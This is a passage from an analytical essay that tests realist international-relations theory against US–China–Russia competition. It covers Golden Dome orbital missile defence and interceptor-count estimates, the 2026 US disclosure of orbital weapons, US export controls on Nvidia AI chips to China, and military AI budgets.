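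In May 2025 Trump said he had chosen a design that combined weapons on land, at sea and in space. He priced it at about $175 billion and promised to have it working before his term ended, as the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in August 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based parts alone could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years, a figure that Xinhua's *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026) repeats. The government has still not published the design, and Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, quotes Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank: "There is no architecture", at least in public.

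The companies have moved faster than the published plans. By August 2026 the Pentagon had committed most of the money it had received, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). SpaceX and Northrop Grumman had completed early ground tests, which checked whether interceptors could receive data from sensors and whether their engines worked (Mullick, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said on 11 August that the companies were moving on to tests in space. These steps are progress, but they are much easier than hitting a missile in its boost phase.

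Golden Dome does not fit well with the prediction that policy stays steady when leaders change. One administration closed the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993, and another revived its most ambitious part in 2025, within a week of taking office. Realists can point out that the Soviet Union had collapsed before the first decision and that China's nuclear forces had grown by the second. But Lair and colleagues describe Golden Dome as more or less Brilliant Pebbles again, 35 years later, and the biggest change they identify in that time is in launch costs. SpaceX's Starlink now has more than 10,000 satellites, so a large constellation is no longer prohibitively expensive, as it was in 1990. It is still very expensive, but a president who wants orbital interceptors can now order them.

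### Why orbital interceptors must be numerous

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and is within reach of any one launch site for only a few of them. At any moment, most interceptors are too far away to stop a missile launched from that site. To estimate how many interceptors a defender needs, Lair and colleagues use a model that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller developed in 1990 for defence against Soviet missile fields. The model relies on the "absentee ratio", roughly the number of interceptors in orbit for each one in range.

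Suppose, as a simplified example, that a missile's engines burn for three minutes and the defender takes 45 seconds to detect the launch and fire. That leaves the interceptor 135 seconds, enough to travel 540 kilometres at 4 kilometres per second. A circle with that radius covers about 916,000 square kilometres, or 1/560 of the Earth's surface. If the interceptors are spread evenly around the planet, the defender needs about 560 in orbit to have one in range, and 5,600 to have ten in range of ten missiles launched together.

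Those numbers depend heavily on how long the missile's engines burn. If they burn for only two minutes, the interceptor can travel just 300 kilometres, and the defender needs about 1,800 interceptors in orbit for each one in range. A rival that built faster-burning missiles could therefore, in theory, more than triple both the number of interceptors the defender needs and their cost.

Published estimates vary for similar reasons. Harrison calculated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, enough for two shots at a single missile. Scoles reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated a need for around 7,800 satellites against ten intercontinental missiles launched almost at once. In its 2025 study of missile defence, the American Physical Society estimated about 16,000 for ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles, which burn quickly.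 Lair and colleagues, who also considered Chinese silos and Sarmat bases, got results from several thousand to tens of thousands, with initial costs from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The defender would then have to keep paying for replacements, because satellites in low orbits fall back to Earth.

On the budget office's figures, the United States needs 780 satellites for each missile in the salvo. A rival could add an eleventh missile at the same site for far less than the United States would have to spend to counter it. Jervis asked how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar of offence, and here the comparison strongly favours the attacker.

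Having many satellites also protects an interceptor constellation less than it protects a communications network. Starlink can lose many satellites and still carry messages, but an attacker can get past a missile shield by disabling only the interceptors over its missile fields for a few minutes. Lair and colleagues call such a system "expensive yet brittle" and think that Russia and China could easily find effective countermeasures.

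If they are right, it is puzzling that Moscow and Beijing worry about Golden Dome at all. Part of the answer, as the earlier table shows, is that the shield only has to cope with whatever survives a first strike. Another part may be that governments tend to overrate a rival's technology. The two governments may also worry less than they say and find the American programme a convenient excuse.

### What Russia and China were already building

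In May 2025 Putin and Xi Jinping responded to Golden Dome with a joint statement that called it deeply destabilising. But most of the weapons usually described as part of the Russian and Chinese response are older than the programme.

China tested an orbital bombardment system in August 2021, more than three years before Trump's order. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes it as a way to overcome future space-based defences, but it seems more like a response to the ground-based defences that the United States built after 2002. A weapon bound for orbit still has to leave China on a rocket, which an interceptor in orbit could attack while its engines burned. Once in orbit, the weapon can approach from the south and avoid radars and interceptors that face north.

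China's nuclear build-up also began before Golden Dome. A country that feared a shield would probably build a larger arsenal, as in the earlier example, but a government planning to threaten its neighbours might do so too.

US suspicions of a Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon became public in early 2024, when the White House told European allies that Russia was considering putting a nuclear device in orbit. According to National Geographic's *There's a Space Weapon Circling the Planet. Here's What We Know* (2026), American officials then linked the project to Kosmos-2553, a Russian satellite testing technology that could help with it. The weapon's likely targets would be satellites, not cities. Deploying it would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and Moscow denies planning to do so.

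The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that Starlink's value to Ukraine probably spurred Russia to develop the weapon. But Russia launched Kosmos-2553 on 5 February 2022, nineteen days before the full-scale invasion. The war may have made the project more urgent, but it did not prompt that launch, and neither did Golden Dome. Golden Dome would, however, give the weapon new targets by putting thousands of interceptors in low orbit, where a nuclear explosion could disable them. A project that Russia began for other reasons could therefore still become its response to American missile defence. This makes start dates alone a poor test of the prediction that one state's build-up follows a rival's. Changes in the pace or purpose of programmes after January 2025 would be better evidence.

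### The announcement of September 2026

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, told a conference near Washington that the United States now had "on-orbit space control weapons". He said they could defend American forces against "hostile adversary action". *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that no public official had made such a statement before. When the host asked for more detail, Meink replied that he had chosen the phrase carefully and would repeat it.

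He did not say how many weapons there were, where they were or what they did. A Space Force spokesperson added only that "space control" could serve "offensive and defensive purposes", according to National Geographic. Most outside experts suspect jammers, which create no debris. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who records the world's launches, thought this a reasonable guess because the United States had already launched several satellites with secret payloads. In *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?*, O'Meara (2026) agrees that jammers are likely but does not rule out something more destructive.

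The Space Force says its aim in operating weapons in orbit is "deterrence", and that the weapons can defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks" (Dinner 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*). The second statement is probably more informative. In such attacks, satellites help missiles find their targets, as China's satellites could do against American ships near Taiwan. If the Space Force has this in mind, its weapons would defend ships by attacking satellites, and Beijing would have good reason to consider them offensive.

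The announcement also followed a change in how American officials talk about fighting in space. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) describes a deliberate effort to speak more openly about it, and an order Trump issued in December 2025 stressed the Space Force's role in attack as well as defence. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Smith that Meink might have wanted to show that the Space Force was a fighting service in its own right. If so, at least part of his audience was in Washington.

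China and Russia both replied within a day. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged the United States to stop building up arms and preparing for war in space, Xinhua reported. Russian spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said Meink's words were direct proof that Washington intended to deploy weapons in space and use them in combat, according to Sputnik. She also accused Washington of ignoring the catastrophic consequences of a war in orbit, and dismissed as "absurd" American claims that Russia was developing anti-satellite weapons. Her denial is hard to believe because Russia destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2021.

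### Rival proposals for arms control

The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026) reports that Moscow, in its reply, promised new United Nations resolutions in October, one against placing weapons in space and another on openness about space activities. Russia and China have long made similar proposals, including a 2008 draft treaty, revised in 2014, that would ban weapons in space and the use or threat of force against objects there. The draft would have closed a gap in the Outer Space Treaty, which does not ban conventional weapons in orbit.

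Washington objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not stop states from developing or keeping ground-based missiles that could destroy satellites. The draft would have favoured China and Russia by prohibiting American orbital interceptors while leaving the two countries with the anti-satellite missiles they were developing. By contrast, the American pledge of 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles favoured the United States. Zakharova called the pledge "laden with hypocrisy" because it did not cover weapons that the United States already had or other kinds it wanted to develop.

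Each government has offered to ban what its rival does better, which is consistent with the prediction about relative gains. In 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese resolution in the Security Council that restated the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, arguing that the resolution should have covered weapons of every kind. The joint Russian and Chinese proposals are a mild form of external balancing, since they take little effort and press Washington to justify its position. But a self-interested proposal can still be worth accepting, as the 1972 treaty on missile defence was: it served both American and Soviet interests, and its rule against interfering with satellites lasted for decades.

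### Inspectors, repair craft and weapons

A treaty against weapons in orbit would also need to define a weapon. In 2020 an American servicing craft docked with a communications satellite that was running out of fuel and took over its steering, keeping it in use for several more years. In January 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the way. Both missions were useful, but they also showed that the owner of each craft could approach, grip and move another satellite. A repair differs from an attack mainly in whether the satellite's owner has agreed to it, which other states can't determine by telescope.

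Inspection missions are even harder to interpret. *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* (Dinner, 2026) describes an exercise in which the Space Force used two privately built satellites to practise its first tactical interception in orbit. A state might need that skill to examine a suspicious satellite near one of its own. Dinner suggests that physical contact could be the next logical step.

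Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign satellite approaching one of its own is a weapon. If an inspection satellite and a weapon would fly the same path, watching the approach does not change that estimate. Now suppose states announce 80 per cent of their harmless approaches in advance but only 20 per cent of their hostile ones. Out of 100 approaches, 16 of the 80 harmless ones and 16 of the 20 hostile ones would come without warning, so an unannounced approach would have a 50 per cent chance of being hostile. An announced one would have a chance of about 6 per cent.

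A custom of giving notice of missions could considerably ease the security dilemma without any agreement on what counts as a weapon. It would work less well once attackers learned to announce their approaches too, and governments are reluctant to give notice of missions they want to keep secret. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told reporters that on this occasion Washington did not separately notify Moscow that it had put weapons in orbit, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

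### Does disclosure deter or provoke?

A weapon cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. If Chinese commanders plan to find American ships by satellite but learn that the United States may be able to interrupt those satellites, they may become less confident that an attack on Taiwan would succeed. Saying little about the weapons also has advantages, since China cannot easily design a defence against a weapon it has not identified. O'Meara adds that even limited openness might make the competition more stable. All three countries have long worked on such weapons, and on this view Meink only admitted what the others already assumed.

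Samson fears that the announcement will backfire. The United States depends on satellites more than any other country and has invested the most in them, so it would lose the most from a war in space. She expects China and Russia to use Meink's statement either as propaganda or to justify their own weapons. Northeastern Global News' *Is an arms race in space on the near horizon?* (2026) quotes the historian Peter Fraunholtz, who doubts that either country will take it passively. Vagueness may also create a risk that its defenders overlook. A government that doesn't know whether the weapon is a jammer or something that could disable its missile-warning satellites may prepare for the worse possibility, which could be very dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

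The announcement's effect depends largely on what Moscow and Beijing already knew. Samson had assumed that the United States had jammers in orbit, because Russia and China have them, and Russian and Chinese intelligence services may well have assumed the same. If so, the announcement will have done little to change their military plans, and both the hopes and the fears about it are exaggerated.

The angry statements of September don't help to decide between these views, because both governments would probably have made them anyway. The next weapons they launch won't help either. Satellites take years to design, so one that China puts in orbit in 2027 will almost certainly have been under way before Meink spoke. If the disclosure provoked them, Russian and Chinese spending, orders and tests should rise faster after September 2026 than before, especially for weapons of the same kind. If it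 deterred them, they should jam American satellites less and make fewer threatening approaches, although a quiet year could have other causes. China may instead mainly add spare satellites and signals that are harder to jam. That would mean it had taken the American weapons seriously and chosen to protect itself without threatening anyone else's satellites, though the same improvements would help its missiles find American ships.

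## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has barred its companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China, although Chinese firms are eager to buy them. These chips do the enormous number of calculations needed to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The controls are a more direct test of the prediction about relative gains than the space programmes are, because the United States never had much space trade with the Soviet Union or China to give up.

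### When a profitable sale is a bad deal

The realist political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the relative-gains argument as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). If a deal brings a state a gain of V and its partner a gain of W, the state values the deal at V − k(W − V), where k measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. The value of k is close to zero between firm allies and high between rivals.

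Suppose country A could earn $2 billion by selling chips that are worth $6 billion to its rival, country B. A should sell if k is below 0.5 and refuse if k is above 0.5. If k is 0.25, the sale is worth 2 − 0.25 × (6 − 2), or $1 billion, to A. If k is 1, the sale is worth minus $2 billion to A, even though it would make both countries richer.

It also depends on what B could get elsewhere, since the sale adds only the difference between A's chips and the next best ones. The table keeps k at 1.

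| Value to B of the chips it can get elsewhere | What A's chips add for B | What A earns | Value of the sale to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6 billion | $2 billion | −$2 billion |
| $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

A should refuse to sell chips while B has no good alternative and sell once B has one, because by then refusing costs A money and barely hurts B. But refusing also helps create the alternative, because B's own chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from A. In a few years, B may have moved from the top row to the bottom row.

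American strategists disagree about how far to restrict China's access to computing power. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think China's aims are clearly hostile and want Washington to deny it computing power as broadly as possible. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen make the defensive realist case that a gap between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security. They think nuclear weapons make that unlikely, and they favour less punitive trade policies.

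### Four years of American rules

The Commerce Department announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. It said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had argued more broadly that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". His aim was to keep a lead over rivals, whatever level of technology either side reached, which is almost exactly what realists mean by relative gains.

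Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China that fell just inside the limits. In 2023 the department tightened the limits to stop this, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20. The 2023 rules also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, so that a Chinese company could not get around the limits by buying through a subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia.

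In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and extended licensing requirements to most of the world. Officials wanted to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and its close partners. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also covered the weights of privately held models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and copying them is enough to copy the model.

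The rule never came into force. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Chip companies and friendly governments had also protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The same administration had just tightened its controls on China itself. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, telling Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later it let sales resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also told reporters that the decision was part of a deal over Chinese magnets.

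In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which by the Commerce Department's measure has six to seven times the computing power of the H20. The government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, under conditions that protected national security. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, under the rule that followed on 15 January 2026 the department would judge applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal, provided that the seller certified there were enough chips for American customers and that independent American testers had examined the exports.

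In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and did not include any in its forecasts, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

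By then Washington was tightening the rules again. In May 2026 the department had reminded exporters that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied. Some companies may have thought it no longer did because of the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig tries to clear up this confusion. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the aim was "to safeguard critical American technology".

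On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Megaspeed rents out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American prosecutors are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies that could not import chips could often rent them abroad until 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued a new rule on remote access, described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

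The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese-owned customers. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so some 760 would reach the limit, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. Exporters also need licences to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's official purpose as stopping customers from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's new term for AI in general.

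As of early December 2026, the United States still bans sales of its best chips to China. It has approved the H200 for sale there, but Nvidia has stopped selling it in China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The November rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

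The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the new rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said overall revenue would not suffer because other customers were already waiting for its newer chips. A company that cannot make enough chips for everyone loses little by turning one buyer away. The controls are still evidence that Washington cares about relative gains, but they would be stronger evidence if Nvidia could not replace the lost sales.

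### Chinese policy before and after 2022

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and featured semiconductors prominently in its Made in China 2025 plan the next year. In 2019 and 2020 the United States cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei from many American products and from chips made with American equipment, which gave Beijing another reason to continue. The existence of Chinese AI chips is therefore weak evidence that China is balancing against the 2022 controls.

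Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is better evidence. Before 2022 it let Chinese AI companies buy Nvidia chips freely, though it was already subsidising domestic chipmakers. In 2026 it refused most deliveries of Nvidia's H200, which was better than anything made in China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing began to admit a limited number of H200s in August under its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 each, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

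Beijing's policy of keeping Nvidia out leaves Chinese AI companies with less computing power now so that China will depend less on the United States later. The timing suggests that the American controls prompted the policy, since ordinary protectionism would also have given Beijing a reason to keep Nvidia out before 2022. That makes it the clearest case of internal balancing in the chip dispute. The policy has had some success. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, says Huawei's latest chips already handle a substantial share of the traffic for one of its models.

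China has also used its hold over raw materials as leverage. According to CSIS, it controls 98 per cent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and processes 90 per cent of rare earths, which go into powerful magnets. It built this position over decades and reportedly used it in 2010, when it withheld rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute.

China's restrictions of October 2025 nevertheless appear to have been a direct reply to the United States. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths and magnets. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, each side suspended its measure as part of a bargain described by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended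 the American rule for a year and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026. China's controls did not add to its own strength, so they are better described as retaliation than as balancing. They worked because the United States could not quickly find another supplier.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's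 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

This too has a precedent. In 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, China restricted exports of the kind of algorithm that recommends its videos. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and the new draft promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. A government worried mainly about relative gains would start by stopping those releases, so the draft doesn't fit well with the realist reading that China now has AI worth keeping from others. The draft also doesn't mirror American policy, because the United States repealed its unenforced controls on model weights five weeks after China proposed to restrict some models. China may instead want the legal power to retaliate. It has threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, according to Global Times'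 *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but has not said what they would be.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead range from overwhelming to slight, depending on what they measure. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. The centre has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

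Chinese models are much closer to American ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

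A figure of 7 per cent means a roughly fourteenfold gap. If leading developers quadruple their computing power every year, that gap equals about 23 months of growth. Chinese models should then be nearly two years behind, rather than three to seven months, if computing power at the largest site were all that mattered.

One reason they aren't is that Chinese companies also train models outside China. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to import. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export controls lawyer, thinks this training may have happened in data centres abroad. A count of chips inside China would not include any chips they use abroad. If rented chips explain much of the discrepancy, the November rule should make the lag grow in 2027, provided the United States enforces it.

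Developers who are behind can also learn from the leaders' models. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the answers of Western models, which saves much of the work of developing a model from scratch. However, they say an AI model largely wrote that part of their article.

Benchmarks are also incomplete. They leave out the stronger models that the leading American laboratories have not released, and they measure how good a model's answers are but not how many copies a country can run. A country with a fourteenth of its rival's computing power might have an equally good model but be able to run only a fourteenth as many copies. Once armies and companies run AI agents in large numbers, that could matter more than a few months' lag in model quality.

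Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They expect different parties to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. The Cold War superpowers could count each other's missiles by satellite, but neither the United States nor China can be sure of the other's AI capabilities. An American official comparing models may think the US lead has almost gone, while a Chinese official comparing data centres may think China is falling far behind. Each would then have a reason to push harder, based on evidence that is accurate but incomplete.

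### Why Washington eased the controls

Nvidia's lobbying is the simplest explanation for the easing. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) describes Huang as perhaps the strongest proponent in Washington of selling AI hardware to China, and as close to Trump. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Policy tightened soon after Huang left. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal. If a company could override the government's judgement about security, realists would be wrong to treat the state as a single actor.

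The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because, besides removing a lobbyist, the scandal drew attention to Megaspeed and embarrassed officials who had been slow to act. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access. Huang's influence was also limited while he was in office, since he failed to prevent either the H20 halt of April 2025 or the guidance of May 2026.

Realists can accept the easing more readily if its purpose was to keep China dependent on American chips. On this view, each sale to a Chinese company takes a customer from Huawei and keeps Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's chips. Washington can also still cut off supplies in a crisis. The strategy is meant to avoid the outcome in the bottom row of the earlier table, where a rival has good chips of its own and no longer needs to buy more. Lutnick's remark about addiction fits this explanation,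 as does Huang's public argument that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States.

But several details of the policy fit poorly with a strategy of making China dependent on American chips. Washington takes 25 per cent of the proceeds, which gives Nvidia a reason to charge more and makes Huawei's chips more competitive. It also restricts chips rented abroad, even though they are the ideal form of dependence, because the hardware never enters China and an American ally can switch it off. The licence requirement does give Washington some control over the supply, so the November rule could still serve the strategy if officials grant licences generously. Beijing's refusals are the bigger problem. By the summer of 2026 it was clear that China did not intend to become dependent, yet American officials were reportedly still hurrying approvals through.

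Good evidence also supports a third explanation, that Washington traded chips for calmer relations and access to Chinese materials. In 2025 Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to magnets. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had acted too late. Trump and Xi have since met for the third time this year, under a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips are still among their main disputes. This explanation fits realism reasonably well, since a state that depends on its rival for rare earths has to make concessions. It probably explains the H20 decision better than either of the others, but it is less convincing for the November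 rule, which appeared on the day Trump left for Asia.

These motives can coexist. A company will favour strategic arguments that are also profitable, and an official who repeats them may sincerely believe them. Internal records would help to separate the motives, especially any assessments that the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon wrote before the decisions on the H20 and H200. If those agencies advised that sales would slow Huawei down, the case that dependence was the motive would be much stronger. Lobbying would be the more likely cause if they advised against the sales and the White House went ahead after meetings with Nvidia.

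Future decisions will also help show why Washington eased the controls. If the aim was to keep China dependent on American chips, the best chip Washington allows would stay slightly ahead of the best Chinese one and improve along with it. If lobbying drove the easing, the limit would depend more on what Nvidia has in stock and who has influence with the president. If the easing was a concession in bargaining over minerals, Washington would offer better chips when China tightens its control of mineral supplies, and withdraw them once American companies find other suppliers.

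Realism would predict very little if it could explain any of these outcomes after the fact. Realists can avoid this by committing in advance to the table's logic that a state withholds what its rival cannot replace and sells the rest. That logic fits the broad outline of US policy, which has kept the best chips from China under two presidents of different parties and eased controls mainly on older or weaker ones. It does not explain why the United States considered sales of the same chip too dangerous in April 2025 but acceptable in July, even though Chinese chipmakers had made no comparable advance in between. Waltz never claimed to predict single decisions, but those decisions are what matter to Nvidia or a Chinese AI company.

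By the same logic, realists of either school should not expect Washington to sell China its newest chips for revenue alone while China has nothing close to them, because the sale would give up relative position for money.

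## Military AI in the United States and China

The American chip controls were partly aimed at China's armed forces. Both countries' militaries had already been working on AI for years, and many people call this an AI arms race. It might instead be a security dilemma without a race, in which each side's projects make the other less safe but neither is spending abnormally. Or the two may be modernising in parallel, as armies did when they adopted trucks and radios, and would be doing much the same without a rival.

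### Scharre's test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of CNAS rejected the term "arms race" for military competition in AI. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more countries, driven by competition between them rather than by domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, possibly as high as 20 or 25.

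Scharre's main evidence was a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and that its largest effects on national power may come through economic growth. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the defence budget and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the winner would be the country whose military makes the best use of the technology.

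In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz argued that AI's effect on the balance of power depends partly on whether the important advances are civilian or military. If companies make them for civilian customers, other countries' armed forces can soon obtain something similar, and the leader's advantage may not last. Purely military advances would spread more slowly. In either case, a country with excellent AI may gain little from it if its officers will not change how they fight.

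Scharre leaves private spending out of his test because most of it does not go into weapons. This omission is a weakness that matters more now than in 2021. Private companies pay for most AI development, so a military can acquire far better AI without much of the cost appearing in its budget. For example, a model that a company trained to write software may also help plan an air campaign, and the Pentagon then pays only for access to it.

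### The budgets of 2026

The Pentagon's request for the 2027 fiscal year looks much more like an arms race. The *FY2027 Budget Request* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, seeks about $1.5 trillion, about 42 per cent more than the year before. According to MeriTalk, AI and joint command systems would receive $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" to be built over several years. The $58.5 billion is nearly 4 per cent of the total request. The 2020 estimate covered only research and development, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to result only from different definitions.

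The sharpest increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which oversees drones and other unmanned systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives its budget as $225.9 million this year and the request as $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. Some of the increase is reorganisation, because the request brings "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, according to a Pentagon official who spoke to Task & Purpose. Much of the money is also not for AI. Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the request, of which only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy".

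Congress may not approve most of DAWG's proposed funding, which depends on a separate $350 billion package, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in April. President Trump renewed his call for the package on 12 November (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). But Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). The Senate's draft, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG, which is 13 times its current budget.

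The outcome of Scharre's test therefore depends largely on one bill. If $1.5 trillion is 42 per cent more than this year's budget, this year's is about $1.06 trillion. Without the package, the request falls to $1.15 trillion, an increase of about 9 per cent before inflation, below Wallace's threshold. Spending on AI and drones could still grow much faster than the total. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would consider giving up some of its most advanced weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if the package failed.

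China's published figures show no comparable jump. Its official defence budget grew by about 7 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, which is faster than Wallace's norm but well short of an arms race. China does not publish its military AI spending, and most foreign analysts think it spends more on defence than it reports. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. An arms race requires two countries to accelerate at once, and so far the public evidence shows only the United States trying to do so.

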